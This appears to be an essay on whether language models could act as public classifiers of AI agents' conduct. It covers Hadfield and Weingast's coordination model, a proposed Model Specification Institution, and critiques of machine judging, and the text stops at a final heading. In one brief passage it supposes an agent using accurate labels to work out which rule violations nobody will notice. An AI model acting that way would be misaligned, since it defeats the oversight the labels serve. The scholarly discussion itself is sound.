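# Language models as public classifiers of permitted and forbidden agent conduct

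## What a public classifier of conduct is and what it must do

A public classifier of conduct is a source that labels conduct as permitted or forbidden. Anyone may consult it, and everyone knows that others act on its labels. Courts fill this role in modern states, and village elders, merchant guilds and religious teachers have filled it elsewhere, often without police to enforce their rulings. The idea now also applies to AI agents, programs that buy, sell and negotiate for an owner over long periods with little supervision. One proposal is that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, could label their conduct. A more elaborate version is the Model Specification Institution, a democratically chosen body that would write rules for AI agents and answer their queries.

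Suppose a large retailer uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. A supplier wins a small-claims case against the retailer over an old invoice, but the retailer does not pay, and its agent keeps placing orders with other suppliers on the usual terms. If no official will collect the money, the only remaining pressure is commercial, with trading partners declining new orders until the retailer pays. Each partner that refuses loses a sale, and one refusal would barely affect a large retailer, though many in the same week would trouble it.

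The suppliers have never met, and they may not agree that the retailer has done anything wrong. One thinks any unpaid judgment rules a customer out. Another considers a month's delay normal, and a third would wait to see whether the retailer appeals. How could they come to refuse together to supply it?

### The coordination model

In *What is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this kind of situation to explain how law can work without a state to enforce it. Their model has one seller and two buyers. In each period a buyer pays a price P for a good worth V. Occasionally the seller can save a cost c by cutting corners with one of the buyers, which may leave that buyer with nothing of value. Only the buyers can punish the seller, and only by not buying for a period. In the retailer's case the roles are reversed, since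 the customer may cheat and the suppliers can boycott, but Hadfield and Weingast point out that the argument does not depend on who sells.

An example shows why the boycott has to be joint to deter cheating. Let P be 100 and c be 55, and let each unit of next period's profit be worth 0.9 today. Over two periods, an honest seller earns 45 from each of two buyers in each period, worth 171 today. A seller who cheats one buyer in the first period earns 185.5 if only that buyer stays away in the second, which is more than the honest seller earns, but only 145 if both buyers do.

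The buyer who was not wronged must therefore give up a purchase over someone else's grievance. Social scientists call this third-party punishment, and it leaves the punisher worse off. Hadfield and Weingast assume that buyers care only about their own trades, not about justice, and that each judges the seller by a standard the others cannot see. A manufacturer who keeps almost no stock, for example, may regard a delivery two days late as a disaster when other buyers would not mind. So a buyer cannot plan to boycott the seller whenever the other buyer is wronged, because she does not know what the other counts as a wrong. It would not help for the injured buyer to announce the wrong afterward, because an announcement the seller could not have predicted cannot have deterred him.

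Their solution is a third party that sorts conduct into wrongful and not wrongful by a method that everyone can follow. They call the method a common logic, R, and the third party a classification institution. Their examples include the English common law, the elders of a village and the Archbishop of Hamburg. Before acting, the seller can privately check how R would label the act. He then acts, both buyers see what he did, and a buyer who feels wronged complains. The institution announces its label only after the complaint. If the label is "wrongful", both buyers stop buying from him for one period.

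Hadfield and Weingast argue that the second buyer gives up a purchase today to show that she will still join later boycotts. If she keeps buying after a "wrongful" label, the other buyer and the seller conclude that R no longer serves her interests and that she will not join any later boycott. The seller then faces no threat of a boycott and can cheat her too.

Whether that is worth it depends on how often the public label agrees with her. Write θ for the chance, in any period, that an undeterred seller does something she judges wrongful, δ for the weight she gives to next period's profit, and r for the share of those wrongs that R also labels wrongful. A boycott costs her one period's expected profit, (1 − θ)V − P. Deterrence then brings her rθV in every later period. If she is sure of the other buyer, she gains by joining when

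r ≥ [(1 − δ) / δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P] / (θV).

With V at 150, P at 100, θ at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, r need only reach about 0.26. For a less patient buyer, with δ at 0.8, it must reach 0.58. The required r is higher still if a buyer doubts that the other will join. The label can therefore miss many wrongs and still be worth defending, though how many depends heavily on how patient its defenders are.

The result proves that an equilibrium exists with two buyers when both must take part in the punishment. A retailer with hundreds of suppliers is a harder case, because each supplier may hope that the others will refuse to deal with the retailer so that it doesn't have to. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that such free riding could destroy the equilibrium in larger groups. They suspect that the equilibrium would survive where only a few people can punish each wrong, but they do not prove it. They also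 leave open how a group comes to adopt one institution rather than another.

The classification institution in this model only labels conduct, and ordinary traders punish violations. Designers of agent systems sometimes link classification and punishment more closely. In the experiments of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents could report one another for breaking norms, and a report could lead to a ban from the system. A public classifier in the sense used here cannot impose penalties, so its labels have no more force than opinions unless others act on them, even when the classifier is official. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) accordingly treats the rule of law as a description of how institutions, beliefs and behaviour fit together, not as a property of any single institution.

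### Why follow the public label rather than one's own?

In a simplified version of the retailer's case, two suppliers must decide at the same time whether to refuse the next order. Refusing costs a supplier 2. If both refuse, the retailer corrects its conduct, which is worth 5 to each. Each supplier therefore gains 3 overall if both refuse, while one who refuses alone loses 2 and one who keeps trading gets 0. Without a label to go by, a supplier can expect to gain from refusing only if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to refuse.

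Now suppose a public source announces "forbidden" or "permitted". If the other supplier follows the announcement, a supplier does better to follow it too. Refusing after "forbidden" earns her 3 instead of 0, and trading after "permitted" earns her 0 instead of a loss of 2. She does worse if she relies on her own judgement, even if it is good. Suppose the source forbids half of all cases and her judgement matches its ruling four times out of five, whether the ruling is "forbidden" or "permitted". She then earns an average of 1.5 per case by following the source and 1.0 by following her own judgement.

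Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from it while the others comply. Traffic lights are the usual illustration. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, wrote the idea down for communities of AI agents. They begin with a game Γ in which agents go about their business, and attach to it a sanction game Γ_S. An agent's move in Γ_S is a classification function C_i, which sorts conduct into cooperative and uncooperative; agent i may then impose a cost on whoever falls on the wrong side. C_−i stands for the functions that everybody else uses. An institution I supplies a distribution A_I over these functions, in effect a recommendation about which labels to apply. It implements a correlated equilibrium if, for an agent i and any alternative function C_i′,

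E[v_i(C_i*, C_−i*)] > E[v_i(C_i′, C_−i*)],

where the asterisks mark the recommended functions and the expectation runs over what the others do when they follow the institution. The left side is what agent i can expect from using the public labels, and the right side what it can expect from using some other set, its own included. (Elsewhere in the paper v_i is a cost that agents subtract from their payoff. The inequality fits the explanation that Sarkar and colleagues give of it only if v_i counts as a gain.)

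This condition concerns coordination and presupposes a motive for sanctioning. Sarkar and colleagues say they do not explore incentives to sanction, and the 5 in the suppliers' example reflects an assumption that a joint refusal was worth having. Hadfield and Weingast's argument about maintaining the threat explains the motive for sanctioning.

The inequality also does not restrict what the labels forbid. A source that banned trade with every retailer whose name begins with M could satisfy it. Researchers use this freedom in their experiments. In Sarkar and colleagues' orchard experiment, a chieftain just names the fruit that everyone should pick. *NormGym* (2026) is a simulated world in which a newcomer must work out a community's hidden norm. It defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by sanctions, and deliberately makes each norm's content arbitrary.

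### The legal attributes

Hadfield and Weingast argue that the source of labels, R, needs certain properties to hold such an arrangement together. They call these properties legal attributes, and several appear in the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's 1964 list of what makes rules count as law. Legal theorists often defend these properties as matters of fairness or as limits on rulers. Hadfield and Weingast make the more practical argument that without them, the people who do the punishing stop taking part.

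| Attribute | What it requires | How a classifier could fail it in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Traders can predict the label for a new case from rules or past labels | Each unpaid judgment needs a fresh query, and past answers are no guide |
| Stability | Today's labels are a good guide to later ones | A software update turns "forbidden" into "permitted" overnight |
| Prospectivity | Labels announced now apply to future conduct | A rule from this week condemns last year's orders |
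| Congruence | The source applies the rules it has announced | The published rule allows thirty days to pay, and the verdicts allow ten |
| Universality | The rules address everyone whose help in punishing is necessary | Only debts to large suppliers count |
| Clarity | Each case gets a definite label | The answer is "questionable" |
| Non-contradiction | The rules do not give one act both labels | One rule forbids the new order and another permits it |
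| Uniqueness | A recognised steward settles conflicts, and everyone consults the same source | Two classifiers disagree, and each has a following |
| Impersonality | The label does not depend on who applies the reasoning | The retailer and the supplier submit the same facts and get different labels |
| Neutrality and independence | Whoever supplies the label has no interest in the result | The retailer's own software vendor runs the classifier |
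| Public reasoning | People can see the labels and how the source reached them | A bare verdict arrives by private message |
| Open process | Interested parties can put in their own facts and arguments | The retailer has no way to show that it has appealed |

The attributes do not all have the same standing. The proof assumes clear and unique labels and shows that they suffice, but it does not show how much ambiguity a group could tolerate. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledged this in 2012 and guessed that a group could tolerate little. In their 2014 review, they made the stronger claim that the model predicts the desired equilibrium will arise only if the institution displays the attributes. Universality is also narrower than the word suggests, because the model does not require the rules to protect a poor or powerless group if the boycott works without that group's help.

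The case for impersonality and openness rests on interpretation rather than on the proof. In discussing impersonality, Hadfield and Weingast considered a source much like a language model, which traders would query case by case and whose reasoning nobody else could reproduce. They conceded that the two-buyer model would allow such a source, but doubted it would be practical because queries would be costly, traders would have to disclose private business, and a single source would run out of capacity as traders multiplied. Software that can answer many queries at once weakens the objections about cost and capacity, but disclosure remains a problem. Generality is also a problem, because a trader who can learn a label only by asking cannot plan around cases she has not yet thought to ask about.

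Some field evidence suggests that, as the model would lead one to expect, people's willingness to sanction depends on how an institution reached its label as well as on the label itself. *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana* (Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi, 2024) presented work on a people of Kenya who rely on elders to settle disputes. Hadfield describes the fieldwork in an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. The researchers gave respondents invented cases, such as a ruling that a man who stole a goat must hand over three, and asked whether they would help the owner collect. Respondents felt less obligation to help when the elders in the story had failed to announce their meeting in all the villages, which custom requires. The team was still analysing its data at the time of the interview, Hadfield gives no figures, and answers about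 invented cases are weaker evidence than conduct in real ones.

### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge model is a language model asked to decide whether described conduct breaks a stated rule. A program first assembles a prompt from instructions, the rules and an account of the facts. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* includes a template for such a prompt. The template describes the model as an expert judge, lists the system's norms and then an agent's recent actions from oldest to newest, and instructs the model to return 1 for a clear violation and 0 for none. The model must consider only the actions and norms provided, without making assumptions about the broader context or unstated norms. For the retailer, the rule might be that an agent may not place new orders while its owner leaves a final court judgment unpaid, and the facts would be the date of the judgment, the sum, and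 the orders placed since.

The model then computes a numerical score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula gives token w the probability exp(z_w / T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where z_w is the score of w and T is a setting called temperature. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Ordinary code then looks for the 1 or the 0 and records it as the verdict.

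Suppose the model will return either 1 ("violation") or 0, and the score for 1 is higher by 2.2. It returns 1 about 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 99 percent of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always chooses the higher-scoring token. At a temperature of 1, ten suppliers who submit identical texts will all receive the same verdict only about 35 percent of the time. If the model writes out its reasons before the verdict, it samples those words too, and an early difference in wording can change the verdict.

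The model cannot check the court's register unless the operator has connected it to one. Without that connection, it relies on the facts that the person asking has typed in. If a supplier leaves out the retailer's appeal, the model answers as if there were no appeal.

### Right, the same for everyone, and known to be the same

A correct verdict can be useless for coordination. Suppose fifty suppliers each have a lawyer who privately and correctly advises that the retailer's conduct is forbidden. No supplier knows what the others have been told, and on the figures above, a supplier who puts the chance that others will also stop trading below 40 percent will keep trading. Judging whether a verdict is correct also requires a standard outside the classifier, such as what a court would hold or what the traders would conclude on reflection, and those two may differ.

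A classifier can also give everyone the same answer and be wrong. Suppose a judge model reliably treats a disputed invoice as an unpaid judgment. Its consistency would then help the suppliers organise a boycott of a retailer who owes nothing. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the convergence condition drives buyers away from a source that misses too many of the wrongs done to them, but it does not depend on how often the source condemns someone falsely. False condemnations hardly arise in the model because the institution rules only when a buyer complains, and a buyer has nothing to gain from complaining about conduct she finds acceptable. A real supplier might gain a good deal from such a complaint, for instance by using the threat of a boycott to get better terms from the retailer.

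People must also know that the verdict is the same for everyone. Suppose all fifty suppliers put the case to one judge model in private, and each receives "forbidden". Each supplier has seen only her own answer. She cannot tell whether the others asked at all, whether they used the same version of the model, or whether they described the facts as she did. The suppliers need common knowledge, in which each knows the verdict, knows that the others know it, and knows that they know she does. A public register could provide this if it showed the verdict together with the rule, the facts submitted and the version of the model, and if suppliers routinely checked it before accepting an order. The retailer's agent could read the same entry and see that paying the judgment would end the boycott.

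## The case for a shared model that agents can query

A public register can coordinate the suppliers only if someone provides a verdict to put in it. The small-claims court has ruled that the retailer owes money, but not whether the retailer's agent may keep ordering from other suppliers in the meantime, and no supplier will pay a lawyer to find out over a single order. Supporters of a shared model expect AI agents to face such questions constantly. A large retailer's purchasing agent might choose among thousands of suppliers for hundreds of products, far too many choices for staff to supervise one by one. If it considers 5,000 orders a day and one in a hundred raises a doubt about what is allowed, it needs fifty answers a day, each before it places the order.

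### Why instructions and training run out

Giving each agent the rules in advance, the obvious alternative to a shared model, can miss situations that nobody anticipated. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) used the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker paid a dollar a box walks around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either, because laws and norms fill in what the contract leaves out. She knows that her employer might dock her pay or fire her, and that people might think her an idiot.

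Those laws and norms also have gaps. A rule that firms must pay court judgments may not specify how soon they must pay, or what they may do during an appeal. People turn to elders or courts to settle such points, but both are too slow for software that places thousands of orders a day. Hadfield makes a related criticism of constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles. She argues that a phrase like "due process" needs a body that decides what it requires, with its own rules about who may argue and what counts as evidence.

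Training also goes out of date. Hadfield's example is mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, when people's idea of acceptable conduct kept changing. Retraining would bring one agent up to date, but coordination requires everyone to change together. Suppose half of the retailer's suppliers use agents updated in March, and the other half use agents last updated a year earlier. The two groups may label the same order differently even if each agent applies its rules perfectly.

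Agents already make these judgments, with or without a public source. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that language models are in effect acting as judges, since they interpret general language and choose among courses of action. They mostly do so under policies their developers wrote. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that the choice of principles is often opaque and gets little public scrutiny. The technical options they list include legal knowledge bases, kept current for each jurisdiction, that a system could query when it has to act. On this view, the suppliers must choose between one public answer and several private ones from the companies that built their agents.

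Another argument comes from the coordination model. Some of the pressure on firms to obey courts comes from people in ordinary jobs, such as a sales manager who won't ship to a company that ignores judgments. If firms replace these people with agents that consider only price and delivery dates, that pressure disappears, and human wrongdoers benefit too. Supporters therefore want agents to join in refusing to trade, which requires a shared label.

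Formally, call an agent ε-competent if its expected payoff, across the communities it might enter, is within ε of what an agent that already knew each community's labels and sanctions would earn. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and take the punishment, ε cannot fall to zero, however capable the agent is. A source that the agent can query lowers this minimum to the cost of asking. Suppose an agent breaks ten unfamiliar rules once each and loses 10 each time, for a total of 100. At 0.01 per query, the same amount would pay for 10,000 questions.

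An agent that is competent in this sense could still break the rules, using accurate labels to work out which violations nobody will notice. Supporters treat compliance as a separate property and would measure it by counting an agent's forbidden actions, whether or not anyone punished them.

### Inside a Model Specification Institution

Some labelling systems already exist online. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites and can withdraw a certificate. Marketplaces publish ratings of sellers, and platforms check uploads against registries of digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. Supporters would adapt all of these to agents, but none can settle a dispute about new conduct. A fingerprint, for example, matches only material that somebody has already classified. Supporters propose the Model Specification Institution to settle such disputes.

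The shared model starts with a group of people, which might be a citizens' assembly, an expert panel, an online jury or an oversight board. The community democratically decides how to select them, much as law governs how judges and juries are chosen, and AI developers do not pick the participants. Whoever controls the selection procedure still holds considerable power.

The members deliberate and write a specification that states in general terms how agents should behave. Because general terms leave room for doubt, the institution also issues an authoritative dataset of examples showing what counts as compliance. It supplies reward models too, which are programs that score an agent's behaviour, in this case by how well it fits the specification. Developers use the scores during training to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Supporters want these reward models to be common knowledge,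 so that developers can train different agents towards the same standard and everyone knows that they have.

When an agent is about to act, it can query the institution through an application programming interface (API), a service that other software can call over a network. The agent describes the action it is considering, and the service returns a classification. Some agents could also read the specification document and reason from it directly. When the document and the examples do not settle a question, the service can refer it to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide. The institution keeps these predictions accurate by regularly putting actual cases before juries.

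A language model fits most naturally into this last step, as the predictor. The rest of the institution need not be a model. The proposal leaves open which doubtful cases should go to people and which to the predictor, and a working institution would have to decide that early.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a related programme, which combines agents that adapt to social norms with democratic regulation that can keep pace with AI. A fixed list of banned words would be a poor substitute for a shared model, as one of the paper's examples shows. Automated moderators that rigidly enforce a rule against slurs end up banning members of minorities who have reclaimed those words.

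### Two supplier cases

In one of the supporters' scenarios, a retailer's purchasing agent reads a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to stop buying from a certain supplier. A retailers' trade association could set up an institution whose document commits members' agents to ignore political pressure when choosing suppliers. Joining would be voluntary. A retailer might join because customers and suppliers value the commitment, or to spend less on supervising its agent.

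What the agent needs from the institution depends on the official's grievance. If the supplier opposed the official's re-election, the agent can probably infer from the document alone that it must not drop the supplier. If the official alleges unfair labour practices, the document may not be enough, because there might be a good reason to drop the supplier that has nothing to do with the official. The agent needs to know whether a court or regulator has upheld the allegation, and whether the labour rules are themselves in dispute. If the supplier has insulted a wealthy local resident, one community might treat the insult as a breach of civility, while another might see dropping the supplier over it as special treatment for the rich. Cases like these need detailed examples or a jury.

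In the unpaid judgment scenario, the supplier who won in court asks for payment before she delivers the retailer's current order. In one version, the retailer cannot do without her, so she can hold back the goods until it pays. In the other, she cannot do without the retailer, and the conduct of other traders may be her only leverage. A neutral classifier should give the retailer's conduct the same label in both versions, although only the second supplier depends on that label.

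Here a state could run the institution. It could also require agents to obey the law, both in their own conduct and in their choice of trading partners, much as banks must refuse to serve people engaged in crime. Suppose the retailer's agent sends an order to a different supplier. That supplier's agent first checks with the service whether there is a valid judgment against the retailer. The service can look this up in court records without a language model, and it finds a judgment that has gone unpaid for forty days.

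The agent then asks the service whether the new order is forbidden. The specification might only require agents to respect valid court orders. Suppose the dataset includes a debtor who paid within ten days, labelled permitted, and one who kept ordering for six months without paying, labelled forbidden. Forty days falls between these cases, so the service predicts a jury's verdict or calls a jury. If the answer is "forbidden", this supplier's agent declines the order, and so does every other agent that follows the service. The retailer's agent could have asked the service the same question before ordering.

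### The orchard experiment

None of this works unless agents can tell which institution the others follow. Sarkar and colleagues tested whether a language model could work that out in their orchard game, set in a village called Skymeadow. Villagers can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. They are told that the village does better if everyone harvests the same crop, although the simulation does not model this benefit. All but one are background agents with hand-programmed behaviour. The other is a newcomer that runs on GPT-4 and is told to "be a good citizen". At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce a crop. The villagers then talk, harvest and criticise one another's choices. Criticism is the only punishment.

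The researchers compared a newcomer with what they call a normative module to one without it. For each action the newcomer considers, the module checks whether the community would criticise it and whether a given chieftain would. If the two answers keep matching for one chieftain, the village evidently follows her. The module tracks these matches with the weighted majority algorithm, which gives each source a weight and reduces it when the source predicts wrongly. Suppose three chieftains each start with a weight of 1, and each mistake halves the weight. After three rounds in which only one chieftain has matched the villagers' criticism, the weights are 1, 1/8 and 1/8, and she holds 80 percent of the total.

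In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the background villagers all picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed her. With only one background villager, the newcomer with the module still picked apples, and more often when there were more kinds of fruit to choose from. With five, it almost stopped picking them. The newcomer without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples even though the others criticised it.

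The second experiment had several chieftains, and the background villagers all followed the same one, who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90 percent of the time in every condition. Without the module it often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it. The researchers measured behaviour once it had settled, which took four to eight rounds, and ran each condition three times.

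The experiment used only three runs per condition, and choosing a fruit is very different from interpreting commercial law. More importantly, nobody asks a chieftain about a hard case, and she never has to apply a general rule. The experiment tests whether an agent can find the authoritative institution, so it provides no evidence about whether a language model could serve as that institution. It also dates from 2024, and a current model might find the right chieftain without a special module.

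In a sample dialogue from the experiment, nearly all the villagers pick bananas round after round while urging one another to follow the elders' advice to diversify the harvest. They coordinate well, but the reasons they give contradict what they do. A public classifier that had to explain its labels would need to give reasons that match them.

The experiment's most useful lesson for anyone building a query service is that the service's influence would depend on adoption. In the module, a chieftain has influence only because other villagers act on what she announces. A new service would start without such a following, however good its answers were. At first, a trade association's commitment or a legal requirement to use the service might therefore matter more than the quality of the model.

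In her 2025 talk, Hadfield described two follow-up projects but reported no results from either. One tests whether the module helps a newcomer detect a "silly rule", one with arbitrary content and no direct effect on welfare. The other gives agents that learn by trial and error a shared authoritative source, which her team calls an altar. The NormGym simulation also concerns how agents learn a community's labels, so it does not provide the missing evidence.

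### Good enough, compared with what?

Research on contract law comes closer to testing the model as an interpreter. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) proposes that courts use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. It begins with the insurance litigation that followed Hurricane Katrina, where tens of billions of dollars in potential liability depended on the meaning of the word "flood". A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and many earlier cases before it held that a flood need not have a natural cause.

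Arbel and Hoffman used ten models, which convert text into lists of numbers, to measure how close the policy's exclusion clause was to phrases describing various kinds of damage. Phrases about floods were close to the clause whether the cause was natural or human, which supported the court's reading. The method was cheap and easy to repeat. They admitted that its results could be fragile, so they used ten models instead of one.

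Arbel and Hoffman's argument holds even if a model is no better than a careful judge, because many people never get a careful judge. They cite a 2017 Legal Services Corporation report that found low-income Americans received inadequate or no legal help with 86 percent of their civil legal problems. A nearly free reading that both sides can obtain would be a large improvement. If the parties can predict the result, they are more likely to settle, and a firm gains less from breaking contracts with people who cannot afford to sue. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman asked skeptics, "compared to what?" In current practice, the answer can depend on the choice of dictionary. The supplier with an uncollected small-claims judgment is much like the litigants he and Arbel have in mind.

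All this assumes that the model's readings are consistent, as *Not ready for the bench* (2025) points out, and Arbel and Hoffman checked only five scenarios, with twenty machine-written paraphrases of each. They also give the model a smaller role than a public classifier would have, because it estimates what the words mean and a judge decides the legal consequences. A supplier's agent could refuse an order as soon as it received a label from a public classifier, with no judge involved.

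Arbel and Hoffman later tested accuracy more directly. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), they hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked readers to predict what the parties had written. *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman's own summary of the research, reports that readers chose from four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. About 465 lay readers were right roughly half the time, and the language models 88 percent of the time. On a contract between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company, practising lawyers scored 37.5 percent, against 61.6 percent for lay readers. Many of the lawyers chose what they took to be the industry's usual term, but these parties had agreed on something else.

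The models showed a similar weakness. They still scored 68 percent when the researchers withheld the contract and asked them to guess, so much of their success came from knowing what such contracts usually say. In a larger test on 119 commercial contracts, they scored 87 percent overall, with 95 percent or more on standard loan documents but only 61 percent on indemnification clauses, which parties negotiate individually. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a market default. If this pattern carries over to conduct, a classifier would do well on ordinary commercial customs and worst where a group of traders had deliberately departed from them.

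The same method would suit a Model Specification Institution. The institution could hold back some jury verdicts, ask the model to predict them, and publish the score.

Arbel and Hoffman also suggest a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties name the model whose reading will be given weight on points their contract doesn't cover, much as contracts already name a governing law. The retailer's suppliers could adopt a shared classifier this way, without waiting for a public body, if each named the same model in its terms of trade. Hoffman is more cautious about contracts that agents write for each other. The masking test measures how well a model recovers what people agreed, and a contract between two agents may have no human understanding behind it.

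### The juries behind the model

Supporters regard it as a strength that people still do the judging when juries decide the hard cases and a model predicts juries in the rest. They don't accept that this makes the promise of machine speed empty. When a member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions would drift away from people as AI entered them, she replied that agents can align with human institutions without taking part in them. She wants to bring the jury, twelve ordinary people judging whether conduct is acceptable, into the process of aligning AI. But she conceded that agents which own property and make contracts might eventually want a say in the rules.

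The number of jury trials need not grow with the number of queries. Suppose the institution sends 400 randomly chosen queries to juries, and the juries agree with the model's prediction in 90 percent of them. The margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points, whether the service answered a hundred thousand queries that month or ten million. But random checks often miss rare problems. If one query in ten thousand involves a debtor who has appealed, a sample of 400 will usually contain no such case, so the institution would also have to seek out unusual cases.

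A model might coordinate traders better than the juries it predicts. If 60 percent of possible juries would forbid the retailer's order, two juries chosen independently would disagree 48 percent of the time. A model that always reported the majority view would give every supplier the same label, "forbidden". But that label would hide the 40 percent of juries that would allow the order, so the institution would have good reason to publish the percentage with it.

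The objection is stronger when agents do something that no jury has considered. The model then has no verdict on similar conduct to draw on, and a real jury needs time to reach one. A purchasing agent can often hold an order for a day, but an agent trading shares cannot. Agents that cannot wait will act on the model's prediction, and if the jury later disagrees, the retailer may already have lost a week's deliveries.

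## The case against letting models judge

A prediction is in practice a judgment if it can make the retailer lose a week's deliveries before any jury has met. Critics of machine judging think no language model should have that power. Some argue that models do not yet interpret rules well enough. Others argue that even a model that interpreted rules perfectly would lack the authority to bind anyone.

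### Reliability and meaning

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, the legal scholars Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in detail that models are unfit for use in judges' chambers. They respond to Arbel and Hoffman and to bolder experiments. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude the briefs from Supreme Court cases and asked it to decide the cases. One start-up already sells an automated arbitrator.

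Grimmelmann and colleagues see two gaps in this work. The reliability gap is that the answers change with small differences in method that should not matter. The epistemic gap is that nobody has shown that the answers measure legal meaning. A survey of cereal buyers might give a very stable figure for the temperature of the sun's surface, but it would measure only the buyers' beliefs.

To show the reliability gap, Grimmelmann and colleagues ran Arbel and Hoffman's Hurricane Katrina analysis four times with the same models, phrases and data. They varied only the vantage point for measuring similarity between phrases and the formula for rescaling the results. With both original choices, they got the original result. A simpler rescaling formula weakened that result. A different vantage point made the analysis fail a built-in check that used unrelated phrases such as "tears of joy", and changing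 both choices reversed the original result. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that Arbel and Hoffman never acknowledged making these choices, and that a judge would have no principled way to choose among the four versions. They don't call the original choices unreasonable.

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Asked Newsom's questions a thousand times, GPT-3.5 answered that the trampoline was landscaping twice as often as it answered that it wasn't. When the questions were more casual, beginning with "whats landscaping mean?", it answered "no" six times as often as "yes". The legal scholar Jonathan Choi has also found that models' legal answers are sensitive to wording. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these ratios are weak evidence about current models. But developers still want chatbots to pick up subtle cues about what a user would like, which is a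 bad quality in a judge.

Supporters most often answer the epistemic gap by saying that models have trained on nearly the whole internet and so must know how people use words. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that a loudspeaker could play the same text to a tortoise without making the tortoise an authority on English. Only tests can show that a model does well, though its training might explain why.

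Testing a model's judgment requires an accepted answer to compare it with. Unikowsky reported that Claude decided 27 of 37 cases the way the Supreme Court had, and that he often found Claude more persuasive in the other ten. If he is right about those ten, the Court's decisions can no longer serve as the standard, and the test measures agreement with Unikowsky instead.

His remark also shows how much weight supporters give to persuasive writing. A well-reasoned opinion used to be decent evidence that its author had worked through the case, but a model can write an equally polished opinion for either side. Predictability is not enough to justify letting models judge either. A rule that always favoured the party with the longer name would be easy to apply and perfectly predictable, but hardly anyone would accept it as a way to decide cases.

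### What would count as evidence of meaning

Grimmelmann and colleagues think researchers could close both gaps, citing trademark surveys as a precedent. When a court needs to know whether shoppers take a name to mean one company's product or a whole type of product, a party can pay an expert to ask them. More than a thousand such surveys appear in reported American cases between 1991 and 2012. Experts have agreed on standards for choosing respondents, wording questions and adding controls, though opposing experts still dispute the details. Judges weigh the survey against other evidence.

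A model's reading would need similar support. Anyone relying on it would have to specify the model, prompt, settings and how they interpret the output, and show that reasonable variations give similar results. They would also have to compare those results with an outside measure of meaning and explain why that measure should matter to the legal question. Each method of questioning a model would need its own validation.

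Scholars can be slow to agree on whether a method of interpreting words is reliable. One example is corpus linguistics, which counts how writers use a word in large collections of text. A Utah judge used it to study whether "discharging" a gun means firing one shot or several in a row. He found 27 uses that pointed to a single shot and one that pointed to a group. Scholars still dispute the method's reliability, even though such a search takes a few lines of code and is far simpler than a prompt to a language model.

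The demand for precision also weakens the proposal that contracts name a model. If the model's answer depends on the exact prompt and settings, the parties must agree on those too, and many of those choices will depend on the dispute. The suppliers might find it easier to write the rule itself into their terms, for example that a customer has thirty days to pay a judgment.

### Why an accurate verdict might not bind

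Grimmelmann and colleagues take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties that a machine lacks. Avery (2026) examines that question in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. Avery calls bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency "easy" problems because people can imagine what solving them would involve. The "hard" problem, which Avery leaves open, is whether a machine's output would still be law if it reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. An operation performed well by a robot is still a successful operation, but law may differ because its authority may depend on people deliberating, justifying their decisions to one another and taking part in its institutions.

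*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) opens with a passage from Plato that helps explain what reasons add to a decision. A doctor who treats slaves prescribes without explaining or listening, while a doctor who treats free citizens investigates the illness, teaches the patient about it, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents. Even if both cured equally many people, only the second would treat patients as entitled to understand and question what happens to them. A retailer that learns from a one-word message that nobody will supply it is, like the slave, given no explanation and no hearing.

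Accountability adds the requirement that a person answer for the decision. American judges have faced sanctions for tossing a coin to set a sentence or to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. Either result might have been defensible, but the judges had not done their job. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom Grimmelmann and colleagues cite, argue that in some contexts those who judge should themselves be vulnerable to judgment. A judge who rules on other people's debts can be sued over her own, but a model has no debts and loses nothing if it is wrong.

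This may be the best version of the argument from accountability, but juries are a problem for it. Juries give no reasons, and jurors rarely answer to anyone for a verdict, yet their verdicts are binding. Grimmelmann and colleagues attribute this to what people believe about how juries deliberate. On their account, authority comes from a process that a society recognises, and written reasons are one of several signs that the process took place.

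### Judging the output

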